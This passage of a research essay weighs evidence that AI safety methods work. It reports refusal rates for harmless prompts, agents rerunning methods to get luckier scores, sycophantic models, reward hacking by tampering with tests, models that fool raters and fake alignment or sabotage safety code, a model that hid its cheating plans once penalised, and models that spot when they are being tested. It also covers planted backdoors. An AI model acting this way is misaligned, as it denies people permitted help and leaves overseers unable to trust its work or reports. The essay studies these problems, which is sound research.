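A second drawback, which doesn't appear in the capability average, is that the model refuses more harmless prompts that look harmful. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused 4.7% of these prompts. It refused 47.7% after the method's ordinary safety training, and 22.3% when that training included extra harmless prompts. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) counts unnecessary refusals as the tax itself. It tested models on questions about culture in 16 countries and found that those trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of ordinary ones, a tax of 11.5 points. The tax varied with a model's training but not its size, and in two families of open models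 each further stage of training added refusals. In some cases a model refused even though its internal probabilities matched how people in the country had answered, so it had the knowledge to answer.

Making a model safer can also take extra computing power, even if it doesn't reduce performance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured how much computing power it took to bring Qwen models of different sizes up to a fixed safety standard, following an analysis plan published in advance. The computing power required is roughly proportional to Nᵃ, where N is the number of parameters. If a is below 1, it grows more slowly than the model does. For false answers, a was −0.05, so a model ten times larger needed slightly less computing power. For stated willingness to behave in risky ways, a was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. The pattern was similar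 in a second family of models. But the requirement rose faster among the largest models than these averages suggest, and the results for sycophancy were too uncertain to classify.

Researchers still disagree about whether some loss of capability is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and says that a slight loss remained even after attempts to reduce it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The newer experiments favour measuring, because the tax varied so much with the training examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds text about well-behaved AI to a model's early training, reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. But these results mostly show smaller losses,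 and they provide little support for the idea that sound safety methods usually make a model more capable.

### Checking that a method does no damage

Developers who accept that a safety method may not improve capabilities can still require that it not harm them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied this check to methods that AI agents had invented. Their work, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, is separate from *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic's April 2026 study of scalable oversight.

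The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

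The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model began at 60% on a safety test and reached 80%, it had closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five such tests. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results, which is zero if even one test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest.

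Every method also had to pass a capability check. The trained model answered 300 exam questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts with instructions that a program could verify. Chen and colleagues calculated a range of plausible scores for each test and rejected the method if the whole range fell below the original model's range.

The best methods passed this check and reduced all ten faults, including on a safety test that the agents hadn't been told about. But the check was quite loose. Scores on exam questions held steady or rose for eight of the ten methods, and maths scores for seven, while scores for following instructions fell for all ten, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of the faults. With only 200 prompts, a method failed only if the score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that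 capability is unchanged.

The ten falls are stronger evidence together than separately. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,024 tries. The true chance is higher because the tests shared the same prompts and some of the same models. Still, the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

A method that does nothing would also pass the capability check. In this experiment, the safety tests separated working methods from useless ones, and the capability check ruled out methods that improved safety by ruining the model's capabilities.

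The experiment also shows why the number of attempts matters. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and a monitor caught cheating in 39 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose ideas for seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the researchers' ideas on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest, because the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

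In a further test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% for good behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This test had broader checks, which rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested.

### Other signs of contact with reality

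Researchers can also test a safety method or measurement by comparing it with something that obviously doesn't work. Wang and colleagues did this with R-Judge, the test that asks whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its score is:

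F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A team whose new method raised a model's score from 0.57 to 0.68 could report a clear improvement even though the model still scored lower than a program that doesn't read the records.

AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models in the comparison, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Testing it on harmless tasks of similar difficulty would help show whether it refused AgentHarm's tasks or couldn't do them.

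A harder test is to predict results on models that nobody has tried yet. Wang and colleagues had found that more capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour. Adding a few more models weakened this result. Before testing another batch, they predicted that the correlation for all the models together would lie between −0.20 and +0.25, and that the new data would rule out the original −0.44. The correlation was −0.16, which was in the predicted range, but the second prediction failed because −0.44 was still within the margin of error. A researcher who hadn't written down both predictions could easily have described this as a complete success.

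For each of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues also tried a leading method from the automated researchers on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the one it was developed on, and the improvement carried over. When the automated researchers had only one safety test, their methods did not generalise.

Tests like these can be much stronger evidence about work on rare failures than a capability gain. Suppose a method for rare failures has a 60% chance of working on an unseen model if it acts on real systems, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If we initially put the probability that it does at 30%, a success raises that estimate to about 72% and a failure lowers it to about 16%. The absence of a capability gain had lowered it by only one percentage point.

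Researchers can also plant a rare failure, as they do in model organisms. Canale trained models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. When the safety training included the phrase, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When it didn't, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. The second result is closer to what a developer would face, because they wouldn't know the phrase.

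## RLHF: a safety method that became a product method

Both sides of the dispute use RLHF as an example. Alignment researchers developed it as a step towards supervising AI systems stronger than the ones they had, and about five years later it helped turn language models into products with millions of users. Few safety methods have made models so much more useful, so its history helps show how far usefulness is evidence that safety research is real.

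### Learning from comparisons

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. A programmer would struggle to write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for doing a backflip and for nothing else, but almost anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system that learns from such choices. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes three processes that run in parallel:

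1. An agent acts in its environment, such as an Atari game, and tries to earn a high score from the reward model.
2. From time to time a person sees two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model learns to predict the person's choices.

The reward model gives each clip a score, r, and a formula turns two scores into a prediction:

chance that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

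If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If the person picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Chess rating systems work in much the same way, predicting who will win from the gap between two players' ratings. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

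With a language model, people compare written answers to the same prompt instead of clips. The model then practises on new prompts, and training makes the answers that score well more likely. But the reward model only imitates the raters, and it makes mistakes. A model that changes enough will find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point:

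adjusted score = reward − β × ln(probability now ÷ probability at the start)

Suppose β is 0.5 and the model has become eight times as likely to give a certain answer as it was at the start. If that answer's reward is 3, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 8, or about 1.04, and the adjusted score is 1.96. An answer with a reward of 2.5 whose probability hasn't changed has no penalty, so its score stays at 2.5 and the training favours it.

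The 2017 experiments had already shown why the reward model needs monitoring. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning and never updated the reward model as the agent improved. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same moves.

### A first step towards overseeing stronger systems

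OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the method as a step towards safe AI. People who write a goal by hand often use a simple stand-in for what they want, or get it slightly wrong, and a system that pursues the wrong goal can behave dangerously.

Christiano's longer-term plan was to help raters judge work they couldn't judge alone. One idea, iterated amplification, splits a hard question into parts that AI assistants can answer, so a person with many assistants can supervise a stronger model. Another, debate, has two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Both need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements, so he wanted RLHF working first.

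Marks, replying to Ngo under *What just happened?*, defends this order of work on scientific grounds. If researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the arguments helped or the model was just benefiting from human labels. They needed results from the simpler method for comparison.

Ngo complains that the next step mostly never came. Christiano concedes part of this in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had expected debate and task-splitting to give interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the work meant to follow RLHF had to wait for stronger models. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on ideas that worked at a smaller scale. He considers this the best argument that his work made little difference.

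### From simulated robots to Claude

The first experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. Training on an Atari game cost an estimated $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage.

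The Atari results were mixed. The agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But on Enduro, a driving game, human feedback produced a capability gain even in 2017. The agent beat a standard one trained on the game's own score. Overtaking is hard to discover by chance, and the raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

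*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language, partly because people usually express complex values in words. Geoffrey Irving, who also wanted to work on debate, had started the team in 2018. The team had to build much of its own software because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. A group led by Ryan Lowe then applied it to the models that OpenAI's customers used, which led to InstructGPT.

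ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It combined ideas from InstructGPT with much of the code for WebGPT, a browsing project that several alignment researchers had joined. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". It kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the browsing, which was unreliable.

At DeepMind, Irving helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, had thought the method was too easy to work. He later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Sparrow became important for Gemini, Google's main family of models.

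Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first paper described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a 2022 paper used RLHF to train for helpfulness and harmlessness. This work led to Claude. Ngo objects that the company was inventing a general assistant and calling it alignment, when there was no such assistant yet to align. At all three companies, people who said they cared about alignment had helped build large language models and then applied RLHF to them.

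### What the first language-model results showed

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers to about 33,000, four to nine answers at a time. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they hadn't used in training.

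Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model over 100 times larger. The results for the largest InstructGPT, also 175 billion parameters, were:

| Compared with | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt showing it how to follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained to imitate the contractors' example answers | 73% |

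However, RLHF lowered scores on standard benchmarks for reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing text prediction, GPT-3's original training task, back into the training. InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still scored lower on translation and two reading tests.

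So the same training made the model much more useful to customers and slightly worse on several measures of capability. GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks if someone wrote the prompt carefully enough. RLHF mostly made those abilities easier to reach, which fits Christiano's claim that it affects usefulness more than raw ability. The RLHF run for the largest model also took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 (60 petaflop/s-days against 3,640). Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more spending on alignment was a better investment than larger models. A company with no interest in safety could have acted on that conclusion for business reasons.

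The safety results were more modest. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text (21% against 41%). Following instructions better made it less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but far more toxic when asked for toxic text. With no such instructions, it was about as toxic. It was no less biased. During training, the raters had put helpfulness to the user first, and the researchers considered the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

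Anthropic's 2022 experiments tested RLHF on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that it helped large models and hurt small ones. On questions asked without worked examples, the average score rose only for the two largest. Part of this gain, too, could come from the models learning to use what they already knew to answer what people ask, rather than from new knowledge.

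### Rewarding each step

RLHF usually gives feedback on a whole answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning that leads to it. Process supervision appeals as a safety method because people approve the method as well as the result, which rewards a model less for reaching a good-looking answer by a bad route.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on competition mathematics in 2023. They collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps and trained one reward model on them. They trained another only on whether the final answer was correct. A language model then wrote many solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the other. OpenAI described this as a negative alignment tax,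 because the method it considered safer also performed better.

On these problems the tax was about −6 points, meaning that performance improved. But the experiment tested whether a reward model could choose correct solutions, not whether the language model became more honest or less likely to cause harm. OpenAI said it didn't know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

Later practice weakens the case further. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, one of the first openly released reasoning models. It had tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but gave up because steps were hard to define and check, and the model could easily exploit the reward model. R1 learned its reasoning mainly from rewards for correct final answers. As a commenter on AE Studio's essay had warned, a company will pass over a method with a negative tax if another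 method gives more improvement for the money.

### The argument about ChatGPT

In a footnote he later added to his defence of RLHF, Christiano makes what he calls a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since a few tenths of a percent of three or four years is about two to six days. He also writes that this is, in some sense, a large effect for one person and that it would be wrong to dismiss it.

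His main argument is that OpenAI could have built something like ChatGPT without RLHF. He thinks supervised training, in which a model imitates good conversations, would have had a very similar effect. In his account, people were astonished in late 2022 because few had noticed how good language models had become, and ChatGPT was free and easy to talk to. Something else, probably GPT-4, would have shown them this sooner or later.

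Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of that. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and he thought supervised training would have given OpenAI much less control over such remarks.

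The two were closer than they first seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. Christiano estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT would make powerful AI arrive one to four weeks sooner. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the $10 billion would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment, and because he gave some weight to the possibility of a much more damaging race.

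Most of the remaining disagreement is about RLHF's share of the speedup. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's figure, it brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks. Christiano gave no share, but a tenth of his figure would be one to three days. Opinions about RLHF therefore depend heavily on whether supervised training could have done the same job.

Ngo cites InstructGPT as evidence that it couldn't. He points to the small model that beat one over 100 times larger, and says the larger model had already had supervised training. In fact, the larger model was plain GPT-3. The relevant figure for Christiano's claim is the 73% preference for InstructGPT over a model of the same size with supervised training. That is a clear advantage, but much less dramatic than beating a model over 100 times larger. The comparison also doesn't isolate the method's effect, because the RLHF model learned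 from the rankings as well as the example answers.

Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, raised another objection, which Ngo reports in a footnote. InstructGPT was trained to please a particular group of raters, so their preference for it probably exaggerates how much better it was. Ouyang and colleagues had checked for a narrow form of this problem. They hired other raters who had supplied no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reward models also predicted the preferences of unfamiliar raters nearly as accurately (69.6%) as those of raters whose data they were trained on (72.4%). So InstructGPT had not merely learned a few people's tastes. But the new raters came from the same contracting firms, and paying customers may want something else. Ngo later accepted that overfitting could shrink the hundredfold figure a great deal.

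Two later OpenAI models allow a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that people had rated highest, and used RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons showing a real but modest improvement. One commenter found the earlier model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT obviously better. Another noted that OpenAI might also have changed the underlying data, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

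Habryka thought better evidence came in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, threatened and insulted users. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the choice between the two methods determined whether a company had a product it could sell. Another commenter blamed poor training instead, because Sydney kept repeating itself and other models without RLHF didn't. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to provoke it.

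One commenter suggested that supervised training may produce good answers almost as often as RLHF but produce terrible ones more often. Average scores would then differ only slightly, but the extra terrible answers would matter a lot to a company worried about its reputation. If that is right, the feature that made RLHF commercially valuable was partly a safety feature, though it addressed embarrassing failures more than catastrophic ones.

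Researchers could settle much of this by taking one model, spending the same amount on supervised training and on RLHF, and giving both versions to the same users, including some who try to make them misbehave. This would show how much quality RLHF added, but nobody has published such a test of the models from 2022. Business records could show how much money came in after ChatGPT, but not how much would have come anyway. No evidence can establish when dangerous AI would have arrived without RLHF, so the figures in weeks and days in this argument are judgements, even if they look precise.

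Christiano also argues that other people would certainly have developed RLHF, and that doing it early let researchers start sooner on its flaws. But if alignment researchers brought RLHF forward by two years to study its failures, companies could also sell products based on it two years sooner. A defender can't count the early research as a benefit and then excuse the early products as inevitable. Ngo regards this habit as motivated reasoning.

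### What the raters reward

RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This is close to training it to produce good answers when people can tell good answers from bad ones, but otherwise they may rate bad answers highly.

Sycophancy is the most familiar example. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied the human comparisons used to train chatbots. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

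OpenAI saw the effect on a large scale in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged users' anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Some testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because the usual tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests behind that decision measured sycophancy.

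This complicates the argument that adoption by customers is an outside check on a safety method. OpenAI had brought the training closer to what its customers liked, and the model became worse for them. In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments with a similar result. The 11 models they tested approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the conflict, yet they rated the model's answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

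Flattery is one form of reward hacking. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how such hacking develops at OpenAI in 2022. Real raters would have been too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected answers more and more strongly for a high score from an imitation. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, true quality roughly followed this curve:

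true quality = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. This β is not the penalty weight in the earlier formula. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, quality rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10. The imitation's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score will see steady progress. The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this down but doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

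People can be fooled too. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave raters a few minutes to check answers to difficult reading and programming questions. RLHF made the models better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. Christiano's 2023 list of work worth doing includes training models to answer correctly where people can't easily check and no other feedback exists.

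Another worry is that RLHF hides problems by removing their visible symptoms. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading a supervisor. He also doubts that companies without RLHF would look for deeper solutions, and expects they would use cruder fixes instead.

An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 supports both the worry and part of the reply. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real training environments where they knew the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as pretending to be aligned and sabotaging the code of a safety project. The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in conversations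 like those prompts but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. More varied RLHF training reduced the misbehaviour, as did preventing the cheating.

### What companies use beside human feedback

Developers have replaced some human ratings with other signals. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers against written principles and its choices train the reward model. The company still used human ratings for helpfulness. Ngo notes that Anthropic later used models to write tests, search for faults and help people answer hard questions. He thinks AI assistance is now so widespread at Anthropic that the company can't reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it.

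RLHF has become one part of a longer training process. In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which teaches a reasoning model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to consider them before answering. Another model judges the answers, so people don't need to write or rate any. For mathematics and programming, many developers now reward results that a computer can check, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning this way, then used reward models based on preferences to make it helpful and harmless.

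Checkable rewards remove the flattery, but models can still hack them. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model had learned to pass programming tests by tampering with them or ending the program early. It often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading its reasoning. When the researchers also penalized the model for such thoughts, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

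Like RLHF, these methods score behaviour and train the model towards a higher score, but they differ in who or what gives the score. The shared design supports Christiano's view that work on RLHF would remain relevant to later methods. It also means the central weakness remains, as Leike's team found in 2025 when it tried to supervise hard tasks with no clear right answer, a goal towards which RLHF was supposed to be the first step.

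### What the success of RLHF is evidence of

RLHF clearly affects real systems. It changed the behaviour of the largest language models of its time, it worked for raters who had supplied no training data, and three competing companies built products with it. People who said in 2017 that training on human judgements was impractical were wrong. RLHF's usefulness was a good sign that the research was real, and it came when such a sign was most needed.

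The case that RLHF lowers the risk of serious harm is much weaker. RLHF can make a model follow instructions, invent fewer facts and refuse dangerous requests, which helps against careless or malicious users if developers train for it. The popularity of the resulting products adds little to that evidence, since customers also liked the GPT-4o update. Ordinary RLHF offers little protection against a model that misleads its raters or behaves well only in familiar conversations, and it can make the problem harder to see. Christiano never claimed that it would be enough. The strongest argument that RLHF has reduced serious risk is indirect. It let researchers study failures and build new methods on it, but most of those methods haven't yet been shown to work on systems that people can't judge.

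Others would almost certainly have built RLHF. Researchers had trained agents on human preferences for years before 2017, though on much simpler tasks, and by 2019 several groups had used human feedback in translation and dialogue. Once language models were good enough to sell, companies had an obvious reason to try it. The timing is less certain. Habryka pointed out that when ChatGPT appeared, no laboratory focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. Irving, who led the work at DeepMind, had also come from OpenAI. This suggests that alignment researchers brought RLHF forward by between several months and a few years, and they share responsibility for what companies did with the extra time.

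## Interpretability: does understanding a model help to improve it?

RLHF changes how a model behaves, so it was likely to affect products. Interpretability only tries to explain what happens inside a model, so it is a good test of the argument that real understanding of a model helps people improve it. According to *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), models that people don't understand are harder to improve.

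People have credited interpretability with several advances. In some cases, research on a model's internals came first and gave engineers the idea. In others, engineers found something that worked and the explanation came later, which is much weaker evidence that understanding a model helps to improve it.

### Induction heads and two new architectures

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, small circuits that continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" comes up again, an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Harry" and makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next. Olsson and colleagues argued that such circuits account for most of a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

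Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to investigate why state-space models were worse at predicting text than Transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A Transformer uses attention, which compares every token (a word or part of a word) with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size.

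Fu and colleagues gave small models two exercises. In the induction task, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In associative recall, it had to remember several pairs. For example, after reading "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", it should answer 2, because 2 followed the first a. The existing state-space models did badly, so the team designed a new layer, H3, that could do both. It handles the example in three steps:

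1. One part of the layer remembers the last few tokens, so when 2 arrives it can detect that the previous token was a.
2. A multiplication then lets the 2 through to a second part, which stores it.
3. When a appears again, another multiplication releases the stored 2.

The team then trained larger models on text from the web and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

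| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between the better of the older designs and the Transformer. But the exercises didn't fully predict performance on real text, where S4D did worse than Gated State Spaces despite beating it on both exercises. With ordinary attention in two of the twelve layers, H3 reached 19.6, better than the Transformer, but Gated State Spaces reached 19.8 with the same change. An engineer who knew nothing about induction heads could have mixed the older layers with attention and got nearly all the benefit.

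In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) replaced attention altogether. They extended the same kind of exercise, for instance by enlarging the vocabulary, and used the results to work out which properties of attention a more efficient substitute had to keep. With 335 million parameters, their design matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less computing. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

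In 2023, people looked for language-model improvements that came from interpretability and found these two cases. The designers confirmed that research on induction heads was a core motivation, so here the interpretability research came first.

Neither design displaced the Transformer. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits H3 with being the first state-space design to close most of the gap, but selective models replaced it about a year later. In these models, the input determines what information is retained, whereas H3 applied one fixed rule to every input. Induction heads also had some influence on Mamba, the best-known selective model, whose designers used an induction task to motivate and test it. AI21 Labs and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention, and researchers have used models derived from Hyena to model DNA.

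So interpretability contributed to a real capability gain, mostly in efficiency. It gave engineers a test that takes little compute and that a new design should pass, and they needed few details of the circuit. They might have found such a test elsewhere, since Jimmy Ba and colleagues had used a form of associative recall in 2016, six years before the induction heads paper.

### Attention sinks and faster models

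Chatbots can save memory in long conversations by keeping only the most recent few thousand tokens, but models that did this broke down as soon as the first tokens were dropped. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues examined the models' attention and found that much of it went to the first tokens, whatever those tokens were. They called these tokens "attention sinks". The attention from each token must add up to 100%, so it has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant.

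They fixed this by keeping the first four tokens along with the recent ones. On one long book, the change reduced the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from over 5,000 to 5.4. Models could then run steadily for millions of tokens, though they still couldn't use any of the text they had dropped. OpenAI's open models of 2025 have a related feature that lets each part of the attention mechanism learn how much attention to discard.

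In this case, looking inside a model led directly to a useful fix. But Xiao and colleagues were working on efficiency, and most of the detailed explanations of attention sinks came after the fix. Their work supports the idea that engineers should look inside their models, but it doesn't show that safety researchers who look inside models will improve them.

A third candidate is weaker. The logit lens, a tool from 2020, reads a model's interim prediction of the next token from its middle layers. Engineers later sped models up by stopping the computation early when such a prediction was already confident. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, gives this as an example of interpretability helping capabilities instead of oversight. He also notes that the speedup's inventors didn't cite the logit lens, so they may well have thought of it independently.

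### Steering and training with internal features

Activations are the numbers that a model calculates internally as it processes text. Activation steering changes them while the model is running. A researcher records the activations for two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference:

new activation = old activation + strength × (activation for prompt A − activation for prompt B)

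If prompt A describes a test and prompt B describes ordinary use, a negative strength should make the model less likely to think it is being tested.

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Jack Lindsey's team there steered the model against its awareness of being tested. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become good at recognising tests. With the steering, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) uses the case as its leading example, noting that the best steering direction came from a single pair of prompts and that the team understood very little of what was going on inside the model. The steering was useful because it made the model look worse, and Anthropic had no reason to use it in the product.

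Steering has come closer to a capability gain in research on reasoning models. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that they differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. The base model could continue sensibly from "Wait" but was bad at producing it at the right time. Letting the base model write the text, while using the reasoning model to determine when to backtrack, recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. But running this combination requires already having the better model, so the experiment explains an existing gain without providing a new one.

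Training methods that use a model's internal features have more potential to improve performance. Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues developed concept ablation fine-tuning to stop a model from learning an unwanted lesson present in every training example. The method finds the directions in the model's activations that correspond to the unwanted concept and removes them during training, so the model has to learn the task some other way. They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in general. The method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without reducing performance on the task.

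With Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, researchers instead add the direction for a bad trait, such as sycophancy, while the model trains on flawed data. Training then pushes the model less toward the trait, and the model doesn't show it once they stop adding the direction. The method caused little or no drop in the model's score on a broad knowledge exam.

Both methods preserve performance without raising it. A developer who could choose what a model learns from its data could use that control to make the model better at almost anything, and the interpretability company Goodfire is counting on this. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* predicts a move from unreliable AI to "intentionally designed systems". Goodfire has tools to sell, and the two methods above are only a small part of this ambition.

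Interpretability could also help sell models without improving them. Amodei mentions that the law requires companies to be able to explain certain decisions, so they can't use a model whose reasoning nobody can follow to make them. He also describes AI systems that predict DNA and protein sequences well but give biologists no insight, and notes that interpretability has begun to help with this.

### Segerie's criticism

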